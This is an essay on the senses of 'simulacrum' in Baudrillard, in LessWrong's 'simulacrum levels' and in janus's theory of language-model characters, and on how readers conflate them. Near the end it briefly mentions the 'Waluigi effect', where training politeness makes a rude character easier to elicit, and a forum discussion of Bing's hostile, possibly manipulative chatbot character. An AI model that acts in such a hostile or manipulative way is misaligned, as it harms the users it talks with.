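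By these rules, Ida's lion warning would probably get a 3, because it fits her role and doesn't mention an AI. "I'm an AI and can't see the river, but tread softly, friend, and watch for lions" would get a 2. These scores are unrelated to simulacrum levels. Ida can score 3 for role-play and be at simulacrum level 1 if she gives the warning because she has seen a lion.

### Replacing the word

When a writer doesn't make the sense of "simulacrum" clear, a reader can roughly test for it by replacing the word with "character" or "sign without a referent", or the phrase "simulacrum level" with "motive for speaking", and seeing which version keeps the sentence true. These substitutes aren't full definitions, and some of Baudrillard's simulacra do have referents.

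In "The ranger's warning and the company's are at different simulacrum levels," you can replace "are at different simulacrum levels" with "have different motives." The ranger wants people to know about a danger, and the company wants to sell flares. The other two replacements don't produce a sensible sentence.

In "The lion on the park's sign is a simulacrum", "simulacrum" means "a sign without a referent", since the park has no lions. The painted lion isn't a character in generated text or a motive.

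One published phrase is harder to assign to a single sense. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether it could ever make sense to speak of consciousness in AI agents built from language models, given that they are "mere" simulacra of human behaviour. The title suggests "characters", which is how he and his colleagues had used the word a year earlier. But "characters of human behaviour" isn't idiomatic English, and the dictionary sense, "imitations", fits the phrase most naturally. A reader of Baudrillard might even read it as "signs of human behaviour with nothing behind them".

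If "simulacra" means mere imitations, the phrase suggests that the agents aren't conscious, much as imitation leather isn't leather, but if it means characters that a model produces, the phrase leaves open whether they are. Shanahan puts "mere" in quotation marks, so he may well be questioning that word, but we can't tell from them which sense of "simulacra" he intends. The test can't settle this either, so it helps to keep both "imitations" and "characters" in mind while following his argument.

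### Two invalid inferences

The first mistake goes from the language-model sense to the levels:

> The assistant is a simulacrum. Simulacra that have lost touch with the facts are at level 4. So the assistant speaks at level 4.

The premise about the assistant means only that it is a character, and characters can speak at any simulacrum level. Ida spoke at level 1 with one prompt and at level 2 with another.

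In his 2023 summary, Zvi gives "What GPT-4 would say" as an alternative description of level 4. He seems to mean that people at this level say whatever fits, as a text predictor might. The description compares these people to a program, and the comparison doesn't depend on calling the program's characters simulacra.

Someone could argue for the conclusion directly. A reader of Zvi's summary said that a level 4 speaker gives the answer an educated person would give, without caring whether it is based on any model of the subject, and handles follow-up questions the same way or evades them. Many chatbot answers have sounded like that. But we would have to check whether a chatbot's answers change with the facts. If Ida stops warning people when the collar readings show that the lion has left, she is not ignoring the facts as Zvi's level 4 speakers do.

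The other mistake goes from the language-model sense to Baudrillard's:

> The assistant is a simulacrum. A simulacrum has no relation to any reality. So the assistant has no relation to reality.

This switches senses and also misstates Baudrillard, who says "no relation to any reality" only of the fourth phase of the image. The conclusion is also false if taken literally. People wrote the text the model learned from, collar readings can alter its replies, and a user who reads about a lion may walk six miles to the next bridge. Shanahan and colleagues think that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" when a chatbot can affect the world through its users or tools such as email.

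### Where the senses do overlap

The company made Ida up, so she has no original and in this respect resembles the figures in Baudrillard's later phases. The resemblance is fairly weak, because it holds for every invented character, including Sherlock Holmes.

The other overlap is with Baudrillard's claim, made about the bombings in Italy, that "the models come first" and that facts arise where they intersect. The language model also exists before Ida's reply. By "model" Baudrillard means something like a ready-made script, such as a far-right provocation, while a language model is a program that computes probabilities. But the program has learned many scripts, including the one in which a wilderness guide warns a traveller about a wild animal. That script was available before anyone asked about this river, and it may be the only reason the reply contains a lion.

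However, people had to write those stories before the language model could learn from them, and some of those writers had seen real lions. Baudrillard's precession also requires the real to follow a model, which in the example begins only when the park closes its path.

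## Humanities readers: Baudrillard's sense meets the language-model sense

Scholars of literature and media usually know the word "simulacrum" from Baudrillard, so they are the readers most likely to think of his sense when someone calls a chatbot's character a simulacrum. A writer who brings Baudrillard and AI together may be applying his theory to an AI product, claiming that his simulacra and the language-model kind are alike, or conflating them by drawing a conclusion in one sense from a statement in the other. An application can fit the facts badly, and a claim of likeness can be exaggerated, but only conflation depends on the word being ambiguous.

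Humanities scholars have reasons to apply older theory to language models. *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), an essay in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association, points out that programmers now get results from language models by wording their requests well, which is more familiar work for literary critics than for computer scientists. The essay also quotes the literary scholar Ted Underwood, who thinks the social theory of meaning we need for language models took shape long before the models did, in the work of Michel Foucault and Roland Barthes. Scholars who apply Baudrillard to language models are likewise drawing on older theory.

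### Applying Baudrillard to AI

Some texts apply Baudrillard's term to language models only in passing. *Large Language Models* (2025), a blog post, describes the models as recombining patterns from millions of texts and so creating "what Baudrillard might call simulacra". The "might" is appropriate, because recombined text would be a simulacrum in Baudrillard's sense only if it also helped settle what people count as real.

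Quelhas Freire's *Simulating Subjectivity* (2024) makes a much fuller argument, about who profits from language models. He borrows Baudrillard's term "simulation", which he explains as a "logic of programmed anticipation and production of 'the real'" by technical systems. The word "simulacra" appears only in the title of a book he cites, and he doesn't cite janus.

Quelhas Freire begins with the claim that digital companies make money from what their users write for free. As he reads Baudrillard, people in a system of simulation have a function even when nobody employs them, because they confirm that the system works by communicating and responding. Baudrillard also speculated that robots and AI might take over this function, and Quelhas Freire argues that chatbots automate it. His example is Reddit's sale of its users' posts to OpenAI as training data. He calls such records of human communication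 the "digital common". Companies train models on it, then charge subscriptions and licence fees for a machine that produces humanlike communication without the humans. He suspects that users may eventually disappear as political participants too.

The Reddit example suggests that Baudrillard's theory may fit language models less well than Quelhas Freire thinks. In his summary, Baudrillard's simulation starts from "models without origins", but the posts that Reddit sold are a large part of a language model's origins. His point about free labour also depends on real people having written them. He could reply that social media had already turned much of this communication into simulation, and he does mention an "already simulated reality", but he would have to show that this had happened on Reddit. He doesn't confuse two senses of "simulacrum", though, because he uses only Baudrillard's ideas.

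Konzack (2025), in *Generative AI, Simulacra, and the Transformation of Media Production*, does rely on the noun "simulacrum", which he takes from Baudrillard and defines as a representation or imitation that "ultimately detaches itself from any reference to an underlying reality". He describes Baudrillard's four phases of the image and argues that AI is filling advertising, film and television with images of the fourth phase, and that audiences are losing the ability to tell the real from the artificial.

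Some of Konzack's examples suit this thesis better than others. Nike made an advert with a simulated Serena Williams, but the real Williams could compare its serve with her own. He also discusses a recording from before generative AI, the 1991 duet of "Unforgettable", for which engineers joined Natalie Cole's voice to a 1951 recording by her father, Nat King Cole, who had been dead for decades. Both voices had originals, although the joint performance never took place. *Nothing, Forever*, a fully automated sitcom, is a better example. If its jokes and living rooms come from other sitcoms, it resembles the red barn that a designer copied from other milk cartons.

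Konzack also worries about audiences who don't realise that AI made what they are watching. That is ordinary deception, and a caption could end it. If Coca-Cola captioned its AI-generated Christmas advert, another of his examples, viewers would learn how the company made the pictures, but their idea of a proper Christmas would still come from the same place. If that idea came from advertising, it came largely from adverts that people drew and filmed without AI. So Baudrillard's theory may well apply to the advert, but not because AI made it.

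Mark Poster, who edited the volume containing the older English version of Baudrillard's essay, wrote that copying an original in electronic media means creating simulacra. Konzack replies that this may stretch the concept too far. Their disagreement is about how widely Baudrillard's sense applies and doesn't involve the language-model sense.

Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, uses Baudrillard less gloomily. He opposes the common view that chatbots merely simulate conversation. He grants that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, but argues that a computer really multiplies numbers and a chess program really makes moves. He thinks conversation is more like multiplication and chess, because it consists partly of addressing someone, responding, and taking up what the other has said. If a researcher puts a hypothesis to a chatbot, disputes its objection and gets a reformulated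 one, the discussion has actually moved on.

Denis accepts that a chatbot, unlike a person, doesn't have to answer for what it asserts or promises, so he calls the exchange a real conversation between unequal parties. He uses Baudrillard's simulacrum and Jacques Lacan's theory of the mirror to help separate this working relationship from the appearance of a subject on the machine's side. On his view, the conversation could be real even if that appearance were an illusion. Objecting that the chatbot is "only a simulacrum" would therefore not show that nothing happened between it and the user.

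None of these writers misuses the word by applying it to AI. Baudrillard wrote about theme parks, polls and television because they were the institutions around him, and his definition doesn't exclude an advert because software generated it. Whether the definition fits is open to argument, and it would help to know what the image refers to, whether anyone can still check it, and whether people have begun to judge real things by it. Konzack is fairly weak on the last question, as Baudrillard often was.

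### Coins and Democrats

A claim that the two senses are alike needs a different sort of test, because it compares them directly. Simmons (2025) makes one in passing in *Heads or Tails*, while working out what it would take for a language model to simulate a coin toss. He names four ingredients of a simulation: a referent, which is the thing simulated and may be "real or abstract"; a simulator, such as a language model; an observer, who interacts with the simulator; and a simulacrum, which the observer sees if all goes well. Simmons defines simulacra as "likenesses that are the products of simulations". He says he first met the idea of language models as simulators in janus's work, and that Baudrillard used this terminology "with somewhat similar meanings".

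The coin shows how far the similarity goes. Suppose that the observer expects heads half the time. She types "flip a coin" and counts the output "Heads" as the coin landing heads. Simmons writes the condition for success as

M_O(Pr_O) = τ_O(M_L(Pr_L)).

The left side is the distribution of outcomes that the observer's own model of the coin predicts. The right side is the distribution of the language model's outputs after she has used τ_O to translate them into heads and tails. A simulation is approximately successful if the two distributions differ by less than a small amount, ε.

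In one of Simmons's examples, the model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. With ordinary sampling, each figure is only 0.01 away from the 0.5 the observer expects, so she would probably accept the result as a coin. But if the software always picks the likelier token, every toss comes up heads, and each probability is off by 0.5. The language model hasn't changed, but the new way of choosing tokens means it no longer produces a simulacrum of a coin.

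So a simulacrum in Simmons's sense has to resemble something, and he can say exactly when the resemblance fails. Such a simulacrum is close to Baudrillard's counterfeits, such as the stucco curtain that looks like velvet, but very different from those of his fourth phase, in which the image has nothing left to resemble.

Simmons doesn't mention a closer similarity between his formula and Baudrillard's account. The formula compares the language model with the observer's idea of the coin, and he says that neither she nor the simulator has direct access to the coin's true causal structure. If she wrongly believes that coins land heads seven times in ten, a program that writes "Heads" 70% of the time will satisfy the formula, and a perfectly fair one won't. Her expectations set the standard, and Baudrillard's example of the Loud family works in much the same way, because the producers chose them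 to match a model of what a family should be. But Simmons's observer can correct her idea by tossing a real coin two hundred times, whereas Baudrillard thinks that such checks have stopped working.

"Somewhat similar" is therefore defensible but barely informative. Simmons draws no conclusions from it about coins or language models, so he hasn't conflated the two senses.

Simmons was more specific in an earlier working paper, *The NaaPS Model for Silicon Sampling* (2025), which discusses a new research method in which social scientists use language models to simulate people or groups they want to study. A researcher might tell ChatGPT to respond as a 35-year-old male Democrat from the north-eastern United States, then ask how he votes. Simmons says that a "simulacrum of a Democrat" now exists if the answers are what the researcher would expect from such a man. The simulacrum is realistic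 only within limits, since it can fill in a questionnaire but can't shake hands.

In a footnote, Simmons calls the simulated Democrat a "simulacrum without referent" and likens him to a simulacrum in Baudrillard's sense, because the text probably doesn't represent any particular living man. That is true, but the Democrat still stands for a group of voters, much as "the average taxpayer" does. If 80% of simulated Democrats support a policy and a good survey finds that 60% of real ones do, the researcher will say that the simulation is wrong, which she can do only by comparing it with those voters. The definition in *Heads or Tails* allows abstract referents, so on Simmons's later terminology the Democrat seems to have one.

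The method itself is much closer to Baudrillard than the missing individual is. In Baudrillard's account, opinion polls supply the "public opinion" that politicians and voters then respond to. Suppose a newspaper polls ten thousand simulated Democrats because real ones are expensive to reach. Candidates adjust their speeches to the results, real Democrats learn from the paper what people like them think, and researchers train the next model on the coverage. Over time, the simulated voters would help produce the opinions they were supposed to copy. This argument would apply Baudrillard to the whole practice, so it would need evidence about newspapers and voters, beyond the fact that each respondent was a character in generated text.

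### A linguist who avoids the word

In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), Jiří Milička, a linguist in Prague, brings janus's account into quantitative linguistics, the statistical study of language and texts. He says he based his framework on janus's essay and on the version of its ideas in Shanahan and colleagues' 2023 paper.

He wants linguists to stop confusing a model with the characters it generates. He says that a researcher who writes that language models can't do something has shown only that she failed to find "an entity based on this model" that can. He also complains that scholars use "ChatGPT" for three things: the character that users meet by default, the whole system with its sampling method and web page, and the bare model. "Simulacrum" would be a natural name for the first.

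But Milička thinks that talk of simulacra and simulators is "inappropriate" for some of the entities a model can produce. Training compresses an enormous amount of text, and a suitable prompt can bring out a character who falls between the people described in that text, or beyond any of them. In his view, such a character isn't derivative and doesn't simulate anything in our world, so he prefers the phrase "entities based on some substrate", where the substrate includes the hardware and the model's architecture. He still writes about "simulated entities" for much of the paper.

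This reasoning will seem backwards to a reader of Baudrillard. Milička avoids "simulacrum" because some of these characters have no original, but the reader may have learned that having no original is what makes something a simulacrum. Milička has in mind the ordinary sense of the word, in which a simulacrum imitates something. He isn't discussing Baudrillard here, and nothing suggests he has misunderstood him. janus's definition doesn't require an original either, so Milička's objection is to the word's connotations. The word can evidently mislead people into thinking either that every character has an original or that none does.

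Milička suggests that literary scholars are well placed to study these characters. Critics already have a theory of fictional "possible worlds", and he thinks each new token can open up several such worlds. He also reports that some characters expect events to follow the rules of stories, including clichés and familiar plots. A humanities reader could study these expectations without settling what "simulacrum" means.

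### How the desert of the real got into Claude's role-play

Baudrillard's words also appear in text that models generate. In March 2024, Murray Shanahan had two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) tried to trace the model's religious and literary images to their sources. Beth Singler, who had done fieldwork among New Age believers and transhumanists, recognised many of the images.

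In the second conversation, Shanahan got Claude to act as a computer with godlike powers, then as the future Buddha Maitreya and as a goddess. Claude drew on Hindu, Gnostic and pagan material and on popular culture, including the rabbit hole from *Alice in Wonderland* and the phrase "the desert of the real". Shanahan and Singler trace the phrase to the 1999 film *The Matrix*, where the character Morpheus says it, and from there to the English translation of *Simulacra and Simulation*. They add that Slavoj Žižek used it in the title of a 2002 book.

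The phrase had changed meaning. Baudrillard uses it to end his reversal of Borges's fable. In his version, shreds of the real lie in the desert. He then argues that we can no longer tell map and territory apart. In the film, Morpheus says the phrase while showing the hero the ruined world outside a computer simulation. The hero has woken up in that world and can compare it with the simulation. Claude's role-play is closer to the film. In one passage, "Reality flickers" and the simulation gutters like a candle, as if it might go out and leave something real behind.

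A reader who recognised the phrase and thought Claude was expounding Baudrillard would therefore be mistaken. The model could also have learned the phrase from the book, the film's script or fans quoting Morpheus, and the phrase's history doesn't show which. Shanahan and Singler suggest that some of the other connections in the conversation reflect correlations between words, perhaps without any understanding of their origin.

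The paper mentions Baudrillard as the source of a quotation and describes Claude's part in the conversation as a character. It doesn't apply his theory or claim that the senses of "simulacrum" are alike. A mention of Baudrillard beside a chatbot's character need not involve any theory of simulacra, and quoting him doesn't make a character a simulacrum in his sense.

### Two readings of "the assistant is a simulacrum"

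Suppose a media scholar finds this sentence in a technical paper about a chatbot that gives financial advice. If she has Baudrillard in mind, she will expect a thesis about lost reality. The chatbot doesn't copy any particular adviser, yet thousands of people may learn from it what good advice sounds like and start to find human advisers hesitant and slow. She will probably also expect criticism, perhaps of the bank that runs the chatbot or of a society that no longer notices the difference.

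In a paper about language models, "simulacrum" usually has a much narrower meaning than Baudrillard's. Calling an adviser a simulacrum means that it is a character in generated text and that we shouldn't mistake it for the model. Its advice can still be excellent.

| | In Baudrillard's sense | In the language-model sense |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The signs of good advice now set the standard for real advice | The adviser is a character, distinct from the model |
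| What would support it? | Customers who judge human advisers by the chatbot's manner | A new prompt that gets a very different adviser from the same model |
| What would weaken it? | Customers who still judge the advice by what happens to their money | Traits that stay the same whatever character the model plays |

These are different investigations, and a result in one needn't affect the other. The bank could replace its cautious adviser with a jolly one in an afternoon, which would support the claim in the right-hand column. The scholar might have to follow customers for years to learn whether their standards had changed.

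A court case that Konzack retells shows the difference between the two senses. The lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to find precedents for a lawsuit against the airline Avianca, and his filing cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. In janus's broad sense, all six were simulacra, because they were things depicted in generated text. Their lack of referents may also remind a humanities reader of Baudrillard, but the court could still tell them from real cases in the ordinary way, and the judge fined Schwartz, another lawyer and their firm $5,000. A better example of Baudrillard's sense would be a legal system in which judges cited the invented cases until they became law.

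Some of the technical vocabulary makes the misreading easier. Shanahan and colleagues write that with a dialogue agent, "it is role-play all the way down". Anyone who remembers Baudrillard's iconoclasts, who feared that the images hid nothing, could take this as the same idea. The *PMLA* essay also uses "all the way down", quoting the scholars Matthew Kirschenbaum and Rita Raley, but there the phrase is about people. According to *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, literary theory at its most ambitious treats the human self as something that a mechanism like language conjures up.

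Shanahan and colleagues claim only that the model has no authentic voice of its own behind the characters a chatbot plays. A reader who put these passages together might think they were also denying that anyone has a real self, but their claim could be true of chatbots without being true of people.

### How common is the confusion?

There is little evidence that humanities readers actually confuse the two meanings. There is no well-documented case of a scholar learning that an assistant is a simulacrum in janus's sense and concluding that it has lost all relation to reality. There is also no well-known explicit statement by a writer on language models that the word doesn't have Baudrillard's meaning. Simmons comes closest, because the phrases "somewhat similar" and "in that way similar" at least imply that the meanings differ.

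A more direct quarrel took place in an online comment thread, where a commenter who knew Baudrillard's work objected that janus's quotation made Baudrillard seem to support the idea that computers can simulate whatever we like. Another replied that anyone who read janus's whole essay would see that it doesn't claim a simulation is a perfect copy. The objection has some force, since janus stops quoting before Baudrillard concludes that such a real is no longer real at all. But the objection is about the use of a quotation, and neither commenter drew a conclusion about chatbots from the two meanings of "simulacrum".

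The lack of documented cases doesn't show that readers get the term right, because few people publish their first misunderstanding of it. The risk is plausible, because janus cites Baudrillard and Shanahan and colleagues use his book's title as a heading, and either could lead a reader to suppose that the language-model sense includes his theory. A fairly simple test would be to give literature students and computer science students the same paragraph calling an assistant a simulacrum, then ask whether it implies that the assistant is fake, that it has no original, or that a different prompt might produce a different character. Half of each group could read "character" in place of "simulacrum". If changing the word changed the literature students' answers much more than the others', that would be good evidence that Baudrillard, or at least something they had learned on their course, was interfering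 with their understanding.

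## Forum readers: mixing the levels with Baudrillard and with model characters

A reader may first meet the word "simulacrum" in a LessWrong post about why people say what they say, and only later in Baudrillard's book or janus's essay "Simulators". That reader may mistake the levels for Baudrillard's own theory, or wrongly assume that a chatbot's character must have a simulacrum level because it is a simulacrum. The first mistake became possible in April 2019, when Hoffman published his exchange with Taylor, and the second in September 2022, when "Simulators" appeared.

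### Whose levels are they?

The LessWrong member DirectedEvolution reviewed Hoffman's "Simulacra and Subjectivity" during the site's review of its 2020 posts. DirectedEvolution traces the idea to private conversations between Hoffman and Taylor, then calls the four levels "a conception of Baudrillard's". But Baudrillard's list concerns how images relate to reality, and Taylor, Hoffman and later writers created the levels' list of motives.

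A commenter calling himself Strawperson wrote the four-line lion example, which Zvi later made standard, under Hoffman's post to explain level 4. He added that people at level 3 want their side to win, while people at level 4 want to be on the winning side. Elizabeth, who had written about the levels herself, said that no other single comment had helped her more. Nothing in Baudrillard's four phases corresponds to Strawperson's distinction.

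The wrong attribution does the review little harm. DirectedEvolution complained mainly that forum writers guess at speakers' motives and seldom predict anything, and compared this to studying blitz chess, in which players have so little time that their bad moves teach us little. This criticism would hold whoever had invented the levels, so the error is a misattribution rather than a conflation.

Hoffman's wording encouraged readers to mix the levels with Baudrillard, since he says that he and Taylor laid out their model "following Baudrillard". LessWrong's wiki page, last edited in May 2026, also traces the framework to *Simulacra and Simulation*. That is a fair account of where the list of four came from. But the same page defines the levels as motives for making statements, and a newcomer who combines the two claims will expect Baudrillard's book to contain a theory of motives.

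The newcomer may also miss that Baudrillard warned against nostalgia for the age of clear signs. Hoffman, by contrast, admits that his sequence has "something of a fall-from grace feel", and Elizabeth wanted a button that would send everyone to level 1 permanently.

### "Insight porn"

When Zvi dismissed most of Baudrillard's book in August 2020, a commenter who had also been reading Baudrillard reported "coming to the same conclusion", that Baudrillard is "far more insight porn than philosophy". The commenter roughly meant that the writing gives readers a feeling of insight without much argument to support it.

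The commenter criticized LessWrong almost as harshly. He was frustrated that the forum had built an elaborate scheme on a misreading of "a sophist", begun by two people who had read only Wikipedia's summary of the book. He thought Baudrillard did not treat honest description as an ideal that society had recently lost and might recover. He pointed out that Baudrillard hated *The Matrix* because its characters can escape the simulation.

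This correction is useful, but the commenter put it in the forum's own terms, writing that Baudrillard thinks "Level 1 is completely vanished and Level 2 is on its way out too". That doesn't follow from anything Baudrillard says about signs. Level 1 is a motive, the wish to tell people what is true. If a pollster sincerely wants to tell readers what her respondents answered, her report is at level 1. Her motive would be the same even if Baudrillard were right that her poll helped to create the opinion it measured. The commenter conflated the two ideas by drawing a conclusion about motives from a thesis about signs.

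The commenter also wrote that people converse in "the 2nd order (level)" and that Baudrillard places all meaning today in the fourth order. Baudrillard's 1976 and 1981 books list only three historical orders. He added a "fractal" stage in 1990, but the commenter was discussing the scheme that LessWrong had taken from the four phases. The commenter was trying to correct other people's reading of Baudrillard, but he confused the phases, the orders and the levels with one another.

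His own proposal doesn't rely on Baudrillard. He thought people mostly talk at the second level. They move up when they might lose access to resources they don't produce, and down when they help produce them. On this view, a farmer would stick closer to the facts when discussing seed with her neighbours than when applying for a subsidy. Another reader said the emphasis on power finally explained why people took "this weird categorization so seriously", but he still wasn't sure the levels were more useful than analysing power directly.

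### A smartphone at level 4

In December 2020, the LessWrong member johnswentworth asked what confusions people had about the levels. One respondent, who named level 4, thought the forum had separated the first three levels from the "Marxist European philosophers" they came from. But descriptions of the fourth still relied on words such as "symbol" and "signifier", which bring much of Baudrillard's theory with them. He worried that readers would therefore fall back on the neat but inaccurate analogy that level 4 is to level 3 as level 2 is to level 1.

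Kokotajlo's grid is based on that analogy, so the answer is in effect an objection to the grid too. The worry about teaching is reasonable, although Strawperson described a level 4 speaker using the example of a focus group, without mentioning signifiers.

Another member responded with a definition of level 4, based on a description he had once heard of a summary of Baudrillard's work. In that description, a simulacrum is a simulation that "breaks off and becomes its own thing" while staying connected to the original. His example was the smartphone, a small computer and games console that can also make calls, which he called a simulacrum of Alexander Graham Bell's telephone. He could imagine somebody calling an iPod with a calling app "essentially a smartphone", but he said nobody describes a laptop with the same app that way, and he concluded that the laptop marks the edge of the simulacrum.

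A smartphone makes no statements of its own, so it can't be at a simulacrum level. The definition describes how one device descends from another instead of speakers' motives for what they say. Anyone who learned level 4 from it couldn't classify the politician who warns of lions because undecided voters like the warning.

The author acknowledged that his definition depended little on Baudrillard. He called it his own "simulacrum of 'simulacrum'" and thought it was useful whether or not Baudrillard would have agreed. But he presented it as an account of level 4, which it is not. This is the clearest example of a forum reader moving from one sense to the other because they share a word.

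### Does the name fit?

Raemon had complained that the levels mix up a label's drift with people's attitude to facts. He also thought that the name "simulacrum" made sense for the drift but probably not for the attitude, which Kokotajlo's grid describes. Others returned to his complaint in the December thread.

A reader raised the objection again in April 2023, when Kokotajlo posted his own version of the levels. The reader asked him to replace the word "simulacrum", which fits only when you think of each level as a simulacrum of the one before. In the grid, level 3 needn't be a distorted version of level 2. The reader also wanted to mention the idea to academics on Twitter without having to explain a background theory. The reader thought most intellectuals already know that people talk to show their affiliations. The levels usually add the idea that people can be honest or dishonest about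 those affiliations too.

Kokotajlo was willing to change the name. He considered "Truth-values and Teams-values", "Four Levels of Discourse" and keeping the existing name, and wondered whether to ask GPT-4.

The objection to the name is a good one. When Mara repeats her friends' warning about the lion to show that she is with them, her motive doesn't imitate her earlier wish to protect a fruit tree. In Hoffman's story, the second world does contain a simulacrum of something in the first, because a manager's title that a company gives as a perk imitates the title of somebody who really manages people. But "a simulacrum of the one before" uses the word in its ordinary dictionary sense, so even the best case for the name owes little to Baudrillard.

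Despite these objections, the wiki page is still called "Simulacrum Levels", so a reader who knows the word from discussions of chatbots has to work out that the page is about something else.

### AI posts under the levels tag

LessWrong members can tag posts, and the tag's wiki page then lists them. The "Simulacrum Levels" tag had 41 posts by May 2026. Twenty-five are older than "Simulators", so their authors can't have been confusing the levels with janus's simulacra. Three of those date from 2017 and early 2018, before anyone had proposed the levels, so the tag evidently means only that somebody thought a post was relevant.

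Anyone applying the levels to AI would have to say whose motive is in question. Hoffman gave a useful example in a comment, although he wasn't thinking of chatbots. An entrepreneur may write a business plan to decide whether her company is worth starting (level 1), or publish a false one so that bigger firms don't notice what she is really doing (level 2). She may write one to feel like the founder of a real business (level 3), or because venture capitalists expect one and nobody cares whether the plan is possible (level 4). If she asks a chatbot to draft the plan, it could produce the same document in all four cases. The levels would apply to her use of the document, whether or not the assistant is a simulacrum.

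None of the recent AI posts under the tag clearly does anything like this. *The Gödelian Constraint on Epistemic Freedom (GCEF)* (austin.miller, 2025) comes closest to asking for a connection. It presents a theory that a mind trying to understand a system it is part of can never build a complete model of that system, and has to "hallucinate" a coherent picture to get by. The post assigns no levels. Its title includes the phrase "Simulation Drift", and austin.miller asks readers for links to "existing work on simulacra" without saying which kind.

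The post had a dozen tags, including the levels tag and others for Goodhart's law, AI takeoff and deceptive alignment. Whoever chose the levels tag was probably matching words or themes. Moderators rejected the post under their rule against work that language models have written or heavily assisted, so a language model may have supplied the word "simulacra". The post is therefore poor evidence of what a forum reader understood.

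dwaltig's *Changing Poison into Medicine* (2025) compares problems in AI training with ideas from Tiantai Buddhism. One of these problems is model collapse. If developers train a model on text from an earlier model, then train another on the result, and so on, rare and unusual material gradually disappears, and the later models lose touch with the variety of the original data. Another is the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching a model to be polite also teaches it what rudeness is, which makes a very rude character easier to bring out.

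The post is about characters and copies of copies, so it has something in common with both janus and Baudrillard. Model collapse also resembles the drift of Hoffman's job titles, because each generation inherits a poorer version of what the previous one had. The motives differ, though, since a firm hands out an empty title because someone wants it, while a model can lose rare words without anyone wanting anything. dwaltig doesn't make the comparison or mention levels, and the post looks misfiled.

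The tag is easier to understand on here-comes-everybody's *PETDC* (2026), a scheme for grading claims that people have to take on trust. A claim gets the lowest grade, D0, if the evidence for it is compatible with deliberate deception. The grade describes the evidence and not the speaker, so a D0 doesn't mean that the speaker is at level 2. An honest villager who was alone when they saw a lion at dusk, and can't prove it, might get a D0 while speaking at level 1. Someone could devise the scheme and give it this tag without having thought about characters in generated text.

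Christopher King's "Imagine a world where Microsoft employees used Bing", from March 2023, is harder to classify. The levels could apply to what Microsoft said about its chatbot. If the company praised Bing in public while its staff avoided it, we could ask whether it believed the praise, wanted customers to believe it, or only wanted to look serious about AI. That would assign a level to Microsoft, not to Bing. We can't tell from the title alone whether King had this in mind, so the post shouldn't count as either an application or a confusion.

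Forum commenters discussing chatbots also keep the two senses apart where they could have confused them. In a discussion of Bing's hostile behaviour, one commenter asked whether another was claiming that Bing had intentionally chosen "this simulacrum" to manipulate people. He doubted it, and thought careless training had produced the character by accident. He used "simulacrum" to mean a character, separate from the model, as janus does. A reader with the levels in mind might have expected him to mention a level number, because level 2 is about manipulation.

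One of the invalid inferences about Ida was that a model has a particular simulacrum level because its assistant is a simulacrum. No well-known comment contains this inference. Zvi's remark about GPT-4 and level 4 comes closest, but it was about people.

### Two wiki pages

LessWrong's *Simulator Theory*, the wiki page for janus's ideas, limits its subject to "the context of AI" at the start. It doesn't mention Baudrillard or point readers to the levels, and the levels page doesn't point to simulators. A student who searches the site for "simulacra" can therefore find either page without learning that the other exists.

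Members nonetheless tag the two subjects separately. By April 2025, the simulators tag page listed about ninety posts, including janus's "Simulacra are Things" and a 2023 question about the goals of models and simulacra. None of these posts is also on the levels page. If people often thought the levels and janus's characters were parts of one theory, we would expect at least a few posts to have both tags.

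On the page for simulators, the word "simulation" seems to have caused more misfiling than "simulacra" has. The page lists "Karpenchuk's Theory: Human Life as a Simulation for Consciousness Development" and "The Fractal Hypothesis: Are We Already in a Simulation?". Judging by their titles, both are about whether our own world is a simulation, which janus's theory of language models doesn't address.

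### A birthday present with two titles

In 2025, LessWrong member datawitch bound a single copy of janus's essays by hand as a birthday present for Fiora Starlight. According to datawitch's *I handbound a book of Janus's essays for my girlfriend*, the book has brass inlays in burgundy cloth, and Starlight edited the essays and wrote a preface.

Starlight also posted the preface on LessWrong. The first version, which she dated August 2025, used Baudrillard's title. It was called *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* and subtitled "Selections from the Work of Janus". By October, she had revised the text and renamed it *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*. In August 2026, the post's old web address still contained the first title but led to the revised text.

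The new title suits the book better because it names both halves of janus's distinction, and readers are unlikely to expect a book about Baudrillard. Starlight gives no reason for the change in the preface, and datawitch's account doesn't mention it. Starlight was rewriting much else at the time. For example, the revised preface compares language models to programs that simulate markets or ecologies, which the first version did not. She may have changed the title to prevent this confusion, or simply because she liked the new one more.

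Neither version of the preface mentions Baudrillard, so a reader of the first version would have had to recognise the allusion without help. Starlight uses "simulacra" in janus's sense, for example when she explains that a model can simulate somebody trying to make friends in a chatroom without being that person.

"Prophecies", one piece in the collection, would still interest a reader of Baudrillard. It is a series of dated quotations that seem to foretell language models. The early ones are mostly real, and a model generated those with future dates. But Starlight notes that some of the quotations with past dates are also generated, and that the later part has gained real ones over the years. So you can't reliably tell from a quotation's date whether a person wrote it. This is rather like Baudrillard's verse from Ecclesiastes, though a patient reader could find out by looking up each quotation.

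### Two cases against none

Two of these comments clearly conflate the levels with Baudrillard's simulacra. One credits him with the view that level 1 has vanished, and the other uses a smartphone to define level 4. DirectedEvolution's review and the wiki page are misleading about who devised the levels, but they draw no false conclusion from the mistake. There is no clear case of a reader confusing the levels with the characters of language models. At least two posts about AI seem to be under the wrong tag, but that is weaker evidence of confusion than a mistaken argument would be.

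Two comments show that forum readers sometimes make the first mistake, but not how often. Both come from discussions about definitions, where people trying to explain a difficult term were more likely than usual to say something odd about it. Readers had less reason to comment if they understood the levels, and may not have known if they misunderstood them.

The lack of cases of the other mistake, taking a chatbot's simulacrum to be something with a level from one to four, is a little more informative. If readers made it regularly, somebody would probably have complained by now, since "Simulators" alone had 168 comments by April 2025 and people objected to the name of the levels within about a year of its appearance. But a newcomer who made the mistake once and soon corrected it would have left no comment.
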